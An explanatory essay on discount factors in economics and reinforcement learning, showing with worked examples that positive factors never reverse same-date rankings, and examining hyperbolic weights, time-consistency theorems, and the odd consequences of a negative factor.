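# Can a discount factor represent changing preferences?

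## Rewards, discount factors and three kinds of preference change

A discount factor is a number that sets how much weight a model of choice gives to future outcomes. Economists use it to describe how people trade benefits now against benefits later. It is also a standard part of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. Because a discount factor makes the value of an outcome depend on when it arrives, it can seem suited to describing a person whose preferences change, such as someone who prefers A to B today and B to A next year.

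On the plainest reading of the question, a discount factor cannot represent changing preferences. A positive factor scales A and B equally if both would come on the same date, so it doesn't change their order. A negative factor does reverse their order, but it does so at every other step, regardless of what A and B are. The answer depends, however, on how the question is read and which model is used.

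### States, rewards and the value formula

A state is a way things can be at one time step, described as fully as the model needs. The reward r(s) is the number for how good it is to be in state s for one step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use the example of a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same food twice in a row. This diner can order pizza on Monday and pasta on Tuesday without any change of preference, because "pizza after pasta" and "pizza after pizza" are different states, each with a fixed reward. If the state description left out the previous meal, the same orders could look like a change of preference.

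The discount factor, γ (gamma), multiplies the weight of a reward once for every further step of delay. A reward due now has weight 1, a reward due at the next step has weight γ, and a reward two steps off has weight γ². The value of a course of events, judged at time t, is the weighted sum of its rewards:

V_t = r(s_t) + γ r(s_{t+1}) + γ² r(s_{t+2}) + … = Σ γ^k r(s_{t+k}), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

Let r(A) = 10, r(B) = 6 and γ = 0.9. One step in A is then worth 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 two steps later; for B the values are 6, 5.4 and 4.86. The discount factor determines how rewards at different dates compare. B now, at 6, is worth less than A four steps later, at 6.56, but more than A five steps later, at 5.90. The opening question, however, is about choosing between A and B at the same date.

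Economists often use a discount rate, ρ (rho), instead of a discount factor. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) gives the weight at delay k as (1/(1 + ρ))^k. So γ = 1/(1 + ρ), and a factor of 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11.1 per cent a step. The higher the rate, the lower the factor. At a rate of zero, the factor is 1 and future rewards count in full. At a rate of −10 per cent, the factor is about 1.11, so later rewards weigh more than earlier ones. The factor becomes negative only if the rate falls below −100 per cent. Even specialists use the terms loosely, and the table of notation in Lattimore and Hutter's paper lists γ as a "discount rate".

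### Samuelson's model and the reasons for discounting

The American economist Paul Samuelson published the formula in 1937 in "A Note on Measurement of Utility", writing it as an integral over continuous time. Fievet (2021) argues in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* that Samuelson wanted to measure the utility of income on a scale where the differences between levels are meaningful, and that discounting was a step towards this rather than a theory of patience. Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spends it over a period. If that person maximises the discounted total of momentary satisfactions, an observer can infer the shape of the utility function from the path of spending. The inference works only if the person's tastes stay the same during the period, so Samuelson assumed constant tastes to make the measurement possible, without evidence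 that people have them.

Samuelson wrote of the "serious limitations" of his analysis and called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that an individual maximises an integral of that form. Economists adopted the model anyway, and Frederick and colleagues say this was largely because it was simple and resembled the familiar formula for compound interest. It gained further standing in 1960, when Tjalling Koopmans derived it from a set of axioms, though he did not claim that it was psychologically plausible. One of the axioms is stationarity, which means that preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Frederick and colleagues think most economists would admit that assuming fixed tastes makes little sense in many situations. Analysts often keep the assumption because it is convenient.

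The most obvious reason to discount is impatience, the wish to have good things sooner. Frederick and colleagues call this "time preference" and use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a later consequence. Another reason is risk: if an agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and cares about nothing after its death, γ^k is the chance that it will still be alive to enjoy a reward k steps away. With γ = 0.9, it has a one-in-ten chance of dying at each step. Lattimore and Hutter mention this justification alongside fixed interest rates, which lead to the same formula. Discounting also makes it possible to compare rewards that go on forever. An agent that stays in A forever collects 10 a step and one that stays in B collects 6, but both undiscounted totals are infinite. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 100 and 60. In reinforcement learning, discounting also makes the standard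 updating procedure converge, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) adds that it generally reduces the error and variance that distant rewards bring into learning. For such reasons, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, researchers in that field often treat γ as a setting for the user to tune, whereas an economist would treat it as a fact about somebody's preferences, so a γ of 0.9 in a program may not reflect anyone's psychology.

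Frederick and colleagues count changing tastes as another reason a future consequence can matter less. The most compelling argument they find for positive time preference comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that fewer of a person's present hopes, loves and ideals survive further into the future, so the later self is somewhat like another person. Parfit meant this as a claim about what is rational. Frederick tested whether people's discount rates were linked to how stable they felt their identity to be, in the only such study the review could cite, and found no link. Even if Parfit is right, his argument supports giving less weight to everything the later self will get, including both A and B, and gives no reason to put B above A. Discounting might be reasonable for someone who expects to change without knowing in which direction, but someone who expects to come to prefer B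 needs a model in which the reward of B overtakes the reward of A.

### Reward, value and policy

Preferences can also seem to change because people use the word "preference" for several different rankings. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, distinguishes them using terms from reinforcement learning. Reward expresses what an agent would prefer to have if it could somehow get it. Value is how desirable a state is once planning has accounted for where the agent can go from there. The policy is what the agent does.

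The post describes an agent that prefers C to A and A to B, but can get from A to C only through B. We can model this by adding a state C with r(C) = 20 to the running example. For an agent in A, staying there forever is worth 100, as before, while spending one step in B and then staying in C forever is worth 6 + 0.9 × 200 = 186. The agent therefore moves to B even though r(A) is greater than r(B), and an observer who inferred its preferences from its movements would wrongly conclude that it prefers B to A.

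If the route from B to C is closed, the only way out of B is back to A. Spending one step in B and then returning to A for good is worth 6 + 0.9 × 100 = 96, while staying in A is worth 100, so the agent stays. Its policy and the order of the two values have both reversed, although the rewards and the discount factor haven't changed. nostalgebraist makes this point with the example of a person who thinks of a clever plan with several steps. If every move counts as a preference, that person's preferences change whenever they think of a new plan.

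A fair test of whether a discount factor can reverse a preference should compare a single step in A with a single step in B on the same date, with everything before and after held equal. In this same-date comparison, the difference between the two values depends only on r(A), r(B) and the weight on that date.

### What "changing preferences" can mean

In "prefers A to B today and B to A next year", "next year" could mean the date on which the person would have A or B, or the date on which the person judges between them. The delay is the first date minus the second. A ranking can shift with either date or with the delay, and people use "change of preference" for more than one of these shifts.

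A preference may change with the delay before a reward. Someone asked on a Monday picks crisps over fruit for that afternoon but fruit over crisps for an afternoon next month, and would give the same answers on any other Monday. The ranking depends on how far off the snack is. In the standard example, a person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but at the same time prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

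Preferences may change with the time at which a person judges a plan. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe someone whose best plan today is to play video games now and clean the room tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, this person would rather play again and clean the day after. Both judgements are about the same day, but the person makes the second one later. An agent is time-consistent if its ranking of future plans stays the same as time passes.

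Preferences that change with delay are easily confused with preferences that change with the moment of judgement, and Frederick and colleagues point out this confusion in the experimental literature. The studies they cite for the money example show that people hold the two preferences at the same time. Researchers implicitly assume that the same people would switch to the $100 if they were brought back thirty days later. This follows only if people weight delays by the same rule on both occasions.

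The rewards themselves may also change. A child who hates olives may grow into an adult who likes them. In the running example, r(A) might drop from 10 to 4 while r(B) stays at 6. This is a taste change, and it need not involve surprise or regret. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines preferring a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and paying a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. On Wednesday this person already wants green for Saturday, and on Saturday they still do. Their ranking for any given day is the same whenever they judge it, however far off that day is, because the reward depends on the date. There is nothing odd about these preferences, but Koopmans's stationarity axiom rules them out.

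The olive example is less clear-cut. If the child doesn't foresee the change in taste and would choose chocolate over olives for a dinner at age thirty, the child's judgement about that dinner will reverse with time, just as the judgement of the person with the untidy room does. An unforeseen change in taste looks like time-inconsistency from the outside, and a single switch in what someone chooses may not be enough to tell the two apart.

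### Counting from now or from a fixed date

The value formula does not specify when the agent starts counting time. Under delay-based weighting, the agent counts from each moment of judgement, so the current reward always has weight 1. Lattimore and Hutter call this "sliding" discounting and describe it as the traditional assumption. Under date-anchored weighting, the agent counts from a fixed starting date and keeps the weights it assigned then.

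Suppose an agent at date 5 is choosing between A and B for date 7. If it discounts from date 5, the delay is two steps, and the options are worth 8.1 and 4.86. If it discounts from date 0, the weight is 0.9 to the seventh power, and they are worth about 4.78 and 2.87. The second pair of values is the first pair times 0.9 to the fifth power, so the order and the ratio of 10 to 6 are unchanged. Samuelson had noticed this, and Fievet quotes his remark that the results are the same whether the individual discounts from the existing point of time or from the beginning of the period.

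He could say so because his weights were exponential and positive. Suppose instead that the weight at delay k is 1/(1 + k), the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting. Judged at date 0, rewards at dates 1 and 2 have weights of 1/2 and 1/3, a ratio of 3 to 2. At date 1, an agent that measures delay from the current date gives them weights of 1 and 1/2, a ratio of 2 to 1, so the nearer reward has gained relative weight only because time has passed. An agent that keeps its original weights keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. Miller and Yampolskiy propose this as a repair for an artificial agent with hyperbolic weights. The agent would rewrite its own utility function, replacing 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay and m is the number of periods since the rewriting. Its later selves would then give each date the same weight as the self that did the rewriting.

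## Why a positive discount factor never reverses the ranking of two states

In a same-date comparison, two courses of events differ only in having A or B on one date, k steps from now. When we subtract one value from the other, all the shared terms cancel:

V(with A) − V(with B) = γ^k r(A) − γ^k r(B) = γ^k (r(A) − r(B))

If γ is above 0, then γ^k is above 0 too, however large k is, and multiplying by a positive number cannot change a sign. So an agent whose reward for A is higher than its reward for B prefers A on every date, and would do so with any other positive γ. With r(A) = 10, r(B) = 6 and γ = 0.9, the values are:

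| Delay | Weight | One step in A | One step in B | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 4.0 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 4.86 | 3.2 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 3.49 | 2.09 | 1.4 | 1.67 |

The gap shrinks towards zero without ever crossing it. At delay 50 it is about 0.02, still in favour of A.

As the gap shrinks, the agent will give up less reward to get A instead of B. Suppose that getting A at delay k requires giving up 2 units of reward now. The agent makes this trade if the gap, 4γ^k, is more than 2. With γ = 0.9, the gap is 2.13 at delay 6 and 1.91 at delay 7, so the agent accepts the trade up to delay 6 and refuses it from delay 7 on. It still prefers A at delay 7 and would choose it if it had to give up nothing, though an observer who saw the refusal might conclude that it had stopped preferring A for that date.

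Because the ratio is constant, gambles also keep their ranking. A 60 per cent chance of A, with a state worth 0 otherwise, has an expected reward of 6, so it ties with a certain B at delay 10 as well as at delay 0. For states on the same date, a positive factor therefore preserves both their order and the relative sizes of the differences between their rewards.

### When gamma is 0, 1 or more than 1

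At γ = 0 the present has weight 1 and every later date has weight 0, so today the agent is indifferent between getting A or B tomorrow. This is a tie, not a reversal, and when tomorrow comes the agent prefers A. At γ = 1 all dates have equal weight, so the gap between A and B stays at 4 for every delay.

With γ = 1.1, a discount rate of about −9.1 per cent, one step in A ten steps from now is worth 25.9 and one step in B is worth 15.6. The gap has grown from 4 to more than 10, and A is still ahead. But the agent would now rather have A later than sooner. Each extra step of delay adds 10 per cent to the value, so a model with γ above 1 needs an end date, or the agent will put A off forever.

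For unpleasant states, the effect on timing is reversed. Suppose a visit to the dentist has a reward of −5. With γ = 0.9, a visit ten steps away counts as only −1.74, so the agent puts it off. With γ = 1.1, the same visit counts as −12.97, so the agent would rather go today. Many people do seem to prefer having a bad event sooner. *Pain Now or Later* describes this as a departure from ordinary discounting, which predicts that people will postpone the event. Psychologists call this preference for sooner "negative time preference".

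In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) asked 35 people to choose between trains of moderately painful electric shocks to the hand, at delays of up to about 15 minutes, and then delivered the chosen shocks. Two participants did not find the shocks unpleasant, and eight always chose the sooner pain, even when it meant more shocks. Of the other 25, twelve tended to prefer sooner pain, four tended to prefer later pain, and seven showed no significant preference about timing. The remaining two preferred sooner pain over short delays but later pain over long ones.

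A constant factor above 1 describes these choices poorly. Powers of such a factor grow at an increasing rate, but in the experiment aversion to a future shock grew with delay at a decreasing rate. Story and colleagues attribute the result to dread, the unpleasantness of the wait itself. Their models add the dread that builds up before a delayed pain to the discounted pain.

Dread can make an agent prefer early pain even when γ is below 1. As a simplified example, let each day of waiting for the dentist have a reward of −1, and keep γ at 0.9. Going today is worth −5, going tomorrow is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5, and going the day after is worth −5.95. The agent goes today, and each further day of delay lowers the value by less than the day before. The example keeps dread constant, whereas in the models that fitted the shock data best, dread intensifies as the pain approaches. The preference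 for early pain comes from the negative reward of the waiting days, so it is not evidence that γ is above 1.

Pleasant events can show a similar effect. *Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* describes an experiment in which the economist George Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice. On average they offered more for a kiss in three days than for an immediate one, presumably because they would enjoy looking forward to it. But a single γ above 1 cannot describe a person who wants both the dentist and the pay cheque today, because it implies that they would rather receive the pay cheque later.

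None of these findings shows a reversed ranking of two outcomes on the same date. The seven participants with no preference about timing chose the option with fewer shocks 88 per cent of the time. A person in a hurry to get ten shocks over with would presumably still prefer five shocks to ten at that moment.

### Hyperbolic and other positive weights

The subtraction at the start of this section also works for other discount functions. If D(k) is the weight at delay k, the difference between A and B is D(k) (r(A) − r(B)), which has the same sign as r(A) − r(B) as long as D(k) is positive. Hyperbolic weights such as 1/(1 + k) are positive at every delay, and so are quasi-hyperbolic weights, which drop sharply after the present and then decline exponentially.

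Wheeler (2025), in *Function-coherent gambles*, obtains the same result in a more general setting, where utility need not be linear in money. He applies the weight D(t) to the payoff before computing its utility, so x dollars at delay t are worth u(D(t)x). At any fixed delay, D(t) is a positive constant, and u is increasing, so more money is still better than less. With one of his hyperbolic functions, D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.5t), $1,200 in five years counts as $343 and $1,000 in five years as $286. If u is curved, the ratio of the two utilities may vary with the delay, but their order stays the same.

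Some discount functions give certain dates zero weight. Under constant-horizon discounting, an agent counts rewards in full for a set number of steps and ignores all later rewards. It is therefore indifferent between A and B if they occur past the horizon, just as an agent with γ = 0 is indifferent between them if they occur tomorrow. When two states occur on the same date, a positive weight preserves their ranking and a zero weight makes them tie, so only a negative weight could reverse the ranking.

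Webb (2026), in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, considers public bodies that commit to a fixed schedule of discount rates while the officials who apply it come and go. Each official has their own utility function, separate from the discount schedule, and applies it to all future dates. If one official assigns a park a utility of 10 and a car park 6, and their successor assigns them 6 and 10, the body's plans for the site will reverse when the successor takes over, even though the discount schedule hasn't changed.

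Webb shows that two officials who share a discount schedule will agree on when an improvement should come, even if their utilities differ and they disagree about what counts as one. Suppose each can improve on a baseline during one of two periods, say the next three years or the four years after that, with whatever that official regards as an improvement. In this model, both will pick the same period because the choice depends only on the discount factors.

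### Judging the same plan at a later date

So far the agent has judged from a single moment. To see what happens when it judges again one step later, take γ outside a bracket in the value formula:

V_t = r_t + γ (r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …) = r_t + γ V_{t+1}

The expression in the bracket is the value formula as the agent will apply it at the next step. Now compare two plans, P and Q, which give the same reward at date t and differ only afterwards. The shared reward cancels:

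V_t(P) − V_t(Q) = γ (V_{t+1}(P) − V_{t+1}(Q))

For any positive γ, both differences have the same sign, so if the agent prefers P today, it will prefer P tomorrow. Repeating the argument extends this to any later date before the plans diverge.

For example, suppose the agent must choose between B at delay 1 and A at delay 4, and no other rewards are affected. With γ = 0.9, B is worth 5.4 and A is worth 6.56, so the agent plans to wait for A. One step later, B is available immediately and is worth 6, while A is three steps away and worth 7.29, so the agent still waits. The gap has grown from 1.16 to 1.29, which is the earlier gap divided by 0.9.

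*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of an agent that abandons its plan. The agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for −16, and receive benefits worth 30 one step after that. Instead of buying or exercising, it can go home for 0. With hyperbolic weights, the agent buys the membership and then goes home.

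An agent with exponential weights never buys a gym membership and then decides not to exercise. At the gym, it exercises if −16 + 30γ is above 0, which requires γ to be above 0.533. It buys the membership if −1 − 16γ + 30γ² is above 0, which requires γ to be above 0.590. So any exponential agent patient enough to buy is also patient enough to exercise. If γ lies between the two figures, the agent would use a free membership but won't pay for one, and this preference doesn't change over time.

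The recursion assumes that the rewards and the agent's expectations stay the same. A person who injures a knee after joining the gym may reasonably change the plan, but discounting doesn't cause that change.

### The theorem on time-consistent weights

The idea that only a constant rate keeps plans stable is older than Samuelson's model. According to HET Website's *Varying Time Preference*, Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that a person who discounts future utility must discount all of it at one constant rate, or their plans will change as the future gets closer. Robert Strotz derived this formally in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time, weights each date by its distance from the present, and may revise the plan at any moment. He found that the consumer always keeps the original plan if and only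 if the logarithm of the discount function changes at a constant rate, which makes the weight at delay t equal to k^t for some constant k.

Strotz called this the "harmony case". In his example, these weights give 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as in 1956, so a consumer who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between those two years will choose the same division in 1957.

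Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose weights may change with age in any way. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent, judging at date k, gives to a reward at date t. The theorem states that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k d_1(t) for every date t from k onwards.

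In other words, the weights that the agent uses at different ages must be proportional to one another over the dates still to come.

One direction of the proof is short. If all the remaining weights go up or down by the same positive multiple, so does the value of every plan, and the best plan stays the best. (In Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 version, α_k only had to be a real number; the later paper requires it to be positive, and a negative multiplier would break this step.)

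For the other direction, suppose the weights are not proportional. Then for some pair of dates, t₁ and a later t₂, the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one differs between two ages at which the agent judges. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. It takes the earlier reward if r is above the ratio and waits if r is below it. If r is halfway between the two ratios, the agent waits when judging at the age with the higher ratio and takes the earlier reward when judging at the other age.

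With the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + k) discussed earlier, the weight on date 2 divided by the weight on date 1 is 0.67 when the agent judges at date 0 and 0.5 when it judges at date 1. Suppose the agent can have either a reward of 0.58 at date 1 or a reward of 1 at date 2. At date 0 it intends to wait, because 0.58 is less than 0.67, but at date 1 it takes the 0.58, because 0.58 is more than 0.5.

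If weights depend only on delay, proportionality implies that they must be exponential. Let w(k) be the weight at delay k, with w(0) = 1. A reward at date t has weight w(t) when the agent judges at date 0 and w(t − 1) when it judges at date 1. Proportionality requires w(t − 1) = α w(t) for every t ≥ 1, where α is a constant. So w(1) = 1/α, w(2) = 1/α², and in general w(k) = γᵏ, where γ = 1/α is the discount factor.

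Skalse and Abate state the theorem for values of γ from 0 to 1, but γ = 0 does not meet their definition of consistency, which requires a strict preference to stay strict. An agent with γ = 0 is indifferent today between A and B tomorrow, but once tomorrow comes it prefers A. It might accept B for tomorrow in return for a trivial gain today and regret this a step later. Lattimore and Hutter's condition excludes γ = 0 because no positive multiple of 0 equals 1.

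Many more weightings are time-consistent when the weights are attached to dates. An agent that fixes any list of positive weights at the start and keeps to it will be time-consistent, because α_k is then always 1. Lattimore and Hutter's examples include "power discounting", which gives date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. At date t, such an agent looks ahead over a period roughly proportional to t, so it becomes more far-sighted with age without going back on its plans.

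Governments use both constant and declining discount rates, and Webb compares them. The United States currently suggests a constant 2 per cent a year for evaluating public projects. The United Kingdom uses 3.5 per cent for delays of up to 30 years, 3 per cent from 31 to 75 years and 2.5 per cent beyond that. If each new government counts these delays from its own date, the relative weight of two distant years will shift as they come nearer. Webb proves that a constant rate keeps comparisons between periods consistent over time, even where officials' tastes change.

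Time-consistency therefore requires more than positive weights, which are enough for the same-date result. A person with hyperbolic weights may decide to wait for A and then settle for an earlier B, even though they never rank B above A for the same date.

### Choices that a positive factor can change

The difference in value between two plans is the sum, over every delay k, of γ^k times the difference in their rewards at that delay. If one plan's reward is at least as high as the other's at every delay and higher at some, that plan has the higher value under every positive γ. The size of γ can decide the choice only when each plan has the higher reward at some delay.

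In the earlier comparison, B at delay 1 is worth 6γ and A at delay 4 is worth 10γ⁴. These are equal when γ³ = 0.6, or γ ≈ 0.843. An agent with γ = 0.8 takes B, which is worth 4.8 compared with 4.10 for A, while an agent with γ = 0.9 waits for A. Both would choose A if A and B came at the same time. They disagree about whether 4 extra units are worth waiting three more steps.

Adding the same delay to both options doesn't change either agent's choice. Moving B to delay 11 and A to delay 14 multiplies both values by γ¹⁰. For the agent with γ = 0.8, B is then worth 0.52 and A 0.44, so the agent still prefers B. Exponential discounting therefore fails to match the common experimental finding that people become more patient when both rewards are further off.

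A worker looking for a job faces a similar trade. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) begins with a model of an unemployed worker whose working life lasts two periods. The worker receives a wage offer and can either keep that wage for both periods or turn it down, live on unemployment pay for the first period and wait for another offer. Suppose the offer is 6, unemployment pay is 5, and the next offer is equally likely to be 6 or 10. Accepting is worth 6 + 6γ, and refusing is worth 5 + 8γ because the average next offer is 8. The worker refuses if γ is above 0.5. A patient worker and an impatient one will therefore behave differently, though both would rather earn 10 than 6.

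As an agent becomes more patient, its choice between two plans can switch and then switch back. Let plan P give rewards of 2, 0 and 9 at delays 0, 1 and 2, and let plan Q give 0, 9 and 0. At γ = 0.2 the agent chooses P, by 2.36 to 1.8. At γ = 0.5 it chooses Q, by 4.5 to 4.25, and at γ = 0.9 it chooses P again, by 9.29 to 8.1. The choice switches at γ = 1/3 and γ = 2/3. Someone who saw only the choices of three such agents might well think they had different tastes, though all three have the same rewards.

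### Passing through a worse state

In the earlier example of an agent that can reach C only through B, the size of γ can also decide whether the detour is worthwhile. Let r(C) be 12 instead of 20. For γ between 0 and 1, the two plans are worth:

stay in A: 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ)

go through B to C: 6 + 12γ + 12γ² + … = 6 + 12γ/(1 − γ)

The detour loses 4 units now and gains 2 units at every later step. The discounted gains add up to 2γ/(1 − γ), which is more than 4 only if γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.5, staying yields a total of 20 and the detour 18. At γ = 0.9, staying yields 100 and the detour 114. Even at γ = 0.9, the agent needs at least three steps in C, because two would recover only 3.42 of the 4 units.

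If γ rises from 0.6 to 0.7, an agent that used to stay in A will start moving to B. The move does not mean that it prefers B to A. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, nostalgebraist draws preferences as arrows between states and points out that people read these arrows in more than one way. An arrow from A to B can mean that the agent would pick B in a single choice with nothing afterwards, or that it will actually move from A to B, taking into account everything that follows.

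Under the single-choice reading, the arrow between A and B points to A for every positive γ, and an agent that takes the detour moves against the arrow. nostalgebraist favours this reading, partly because it matches usual practice in reinforcement learning, where the designer specifies rewards before asking which states the agent can reach.

If the arrow represents the agent's actual movements, its direction depends on γ as well as on which routes are open, and it reverses at γ = 2/3. The diagrams in nostalgebraist's post have no numbers, and nostalgebraist assumes in a footnote that discounting is too weak to make the detour not worth taking. With the rewards used here, that means γ is above 2/3.

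One commenter on the post objected that preferences properly concern whole histories, not states at a time. On that view, the agent is comparing "stay in A indefinitely" with "be in B for a little while and then in C", not A with B. nostalgebraist replied that people do not have ready-made preferences about complete life histories and would have to work them out from preferences about the events within them. The value formula does this, with γ setting the weight on each date. Changing γ can therefore reorder two histories that differ on several dates, as it does here, but changing it from one positive value to another cannot reorder two that differ only in having A or B on one date.

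## What a negative discount factor would imply

If γ is negative, its powers alternate in sign: the weight is positive now, negative at the next step and positive again at the one after. With r(A) = 10, r(B) = 6 and γ = −0.9, a single step in each state has these values:

| Delay | Weight | One step in A | One step in B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 1 | −0.9 | −9 | −5.4 | B |
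| 2 | 0.81 | 8.1 | 4.86 | A |
| 3 | −0.729 | −7.29 | −4.37 | B |

A negative discount factor can reverse an agent's preference between two states reached on the same date, which no positive factor can do. But the reversal depends only on whether the delay is an odd or even number of steps. If the states have unequal rewards, the agent prefers the one with the higher reward at even delays and the one with the lower reward at odd delays.

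The usual reasons for discounting don't justify a negative discount factor. An agent can't have a −0.9 chance of surviving to the next step. A factor of −0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of −211 per cent a step, which would turn £100 of savings into a debt of £111 after one step. Economists use negative discount rates for unpleasant tasks, but those rates give a factor above 1.

### Counting from a fixed date or from the present

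When the discount factor is negative, the agent's rankings depend heavily on whether it counts time from a fixed date or from each moment of judgement, a choice that makes no difference when the factor is positive.

Under date-anchored weighting, the agent sets its weights once, at date 0. It wants A on even dates and B, the state with the lower reward, on odd dates, and these preferences stay the same at whatever date it evaluates them. If it can choose freely each day, it plans A, B, A, B and carries out the plan.

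Under delay-based weighting, the current date always has weight 1, so the pattern of rankings shifts along with the present:

| Judged at | For date 0 | For date 1 | For date 2 | For date 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | A | B | A | B |
| Date 1 | – | A | B | A |
| Date 2 | – | – | A | B |
| Date 3 | – | – | – | A |

Each column alternates from top to bottom, so the agent reverses its preference about every future date at every step. Yet if it can choose freely each day, it always chooses A and plans to have B the next day. An observer who saw only its choices would think it had an ordinary positive discount factor.

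A rescaling that is harmless when all weights are positive can change an agent's plans when some are negative. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) gives each date a weight and divides the value at each date by the sum of the weights from that date onward. Hutter assumes that all the weights are positive, so this division can't alter any ranking. With weights of (−0.9)^t, the sum is 0.526 at date 0 and −0.474 at date 1, and it keeps alternating in sign. Dividing by a negative number reverses the ranking on odd dates, so an agent that never changed its plans becomes one that changes them at every step.

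### Why each step reverses the ranking

The reversal under delay-based weighting follows from the recursion V_t = r_t + γ V_{t+1}. If two plans differ only from tomorrow onwards, the difference between their values today is γ times the difference tomorrow, so a negative γ reverses their ranking. With γ = −0.9, a plan that is better by 10 when the agent evaluates it tomorrow is worse by 9 when the agent evaluates it today.

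An agent with a negative discount factor will give up reward today to get less reward tomorrow. Suppose the discount factor is −0.9, and the agent can have either state A, with a reward of 10, both today and tomorrow, or a state with a reward of 8 today and nothing tomorrow. The first plan is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and the second is worth 8, so the agent gives up 2 units today to lose 10 tomorrow. It would give up as many as 9 units today to lose them. An impatient person gives tomorrow's pleasure less weight than today's, but doesn't give up pleasure today to prevent it.

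Over two steps the weight is γ² = 0.81, which is positive, so the agent at date 0 agrees with the agent at date 2 about everything from date 2 onwards. But it disagrees with the agent at date 1 about everything from date 1 onwards. It is as if two people with opposite interests took turns making the decisions, one on even dates and the other on odd dates.

### Where the time-consistency proof needs a positive multiplier

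Under the theorem on time-consistent weights, an agent's weights at different ages must be proportional to one another. Delay-based weights with γ = −0.9 meet this condition. At date 0, the agent gives dates 1, 2 and 3 weights of −0.9, 0.81 and −0.729. At date 1, it gives them weights of 1, −0.9 and 0.81, which are the earlier weights multiplied by about −1.11. The 2011 paper by Lattimore and Hutter allows the multiplier to be any real number, so this agent could seem to be time-consistent under its theorem.

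A negative multiplier breaks one direction of the proof, as noted earlier, because it turns the agent's favourite plan into its least favourite.

In the other direction of the proof, Lattimore and Hutter choose a pair of rewards that tie when the agent judges at one age, note that they must also tie at the other age, and conclude that the weights are proportional. This doesn't show that the constant of proportionality is positive, because multiplying the weights by a negative number also preserves ties.

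The theorem is still correct in its own setting, where a negative multiplier can't arise because the paper restricts weights to the range from 0 to 1 and requires at least one of the remaining weights to be positive. Strotz's older version also excludes negative weights, because it uses the logarithm of the discount function, and negative numbers have no real logarithm.

### Pitis's axiom of dynamic consistency

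These theorems assume positive weights. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) instead derives them from axioms about rational preference. The preferences are over "prospects", each of which is a starting state and a policy to follow from then on.

The relevant axiom is dynamic consistency. It applies to two prospects that start in the same state with the same action and differ only in what the agent does afterwards. Before acting, the agent should prefer the first prospect to the second if and only if, after acting, it prefers the first continuation to the second. Pitis requires this agreement only before the agent learns the outcome of its action, so the agent can still change its preference in response to the outcome.

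The argument also uses the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms, some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales measure the same temperatures. Any two functions u and u′ that represent the same preferences satisfy u′ = α + βu, where β must be positive because a negative β would reverse the order of the gambles.

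Pitis combines the two. By dynamic consistency, the agent's utilities before and after an action represent the same preferences over continuations, so

utility before = α + β × (expected utility after), with β > 0.

Here α is the reward for the action and β is the discount factor. In this derivation β may vary by state and action and may be above 1, but it must be positive. If β were −0.9, the agent would prefer one of two continuations before acting and the other afterwards, which the axiom forbids.

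A date-anchored agent keeps to its plans even when its factor is negative, but this alone doesn't make it a counterexample, because Pitis also assumes that preferences depend on the date and past events only through the current state. The date-anchored agent meets this condition only if its state description records whether the date is odd or even. Pitis gives a construction that adds this kind of information to the state.

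With the date recorded, the agent has an ordinary discount factor of +0.9 and rewards that change sign from one date to the next. A at date t contributes (−0.9)^t × 10, which equals 0.9^t × 10 on an even date and 0.9^t × (−10) on an odd one. The agent's plans are stable because its discount factor is positive, and its ranking of A and B changes because its rewards change sign.

### Paying to commit and then paying to undo it

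A common argument against unstable preferences is that a trader can exploit them. The agent pays for a change, later pays to reverse it, and ends up where it started with less money. Suppose a delay-based agent with γ = −0.9 gets nothing at date 0 and will be free to choose between A and B at date 1. Left alone, it will choose A. But at date 0 it would rather get B at date 1, so it pays a trader 1 unit for a contract that binds it to B. At date 1 it prefers A, so it pays the trader 3 units to cancel the contract.

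| Course of events | Reward at date 0 | Reward at date 1 | Value judged at date 0 | Value judged at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, then A | 0 | 10 | −9 | 10 |
| Contract, then B | −1 | 6 | −6.4 | 6 |
| Contract, cancelled, then A | −1 | 7 | −7.3 | 7 |

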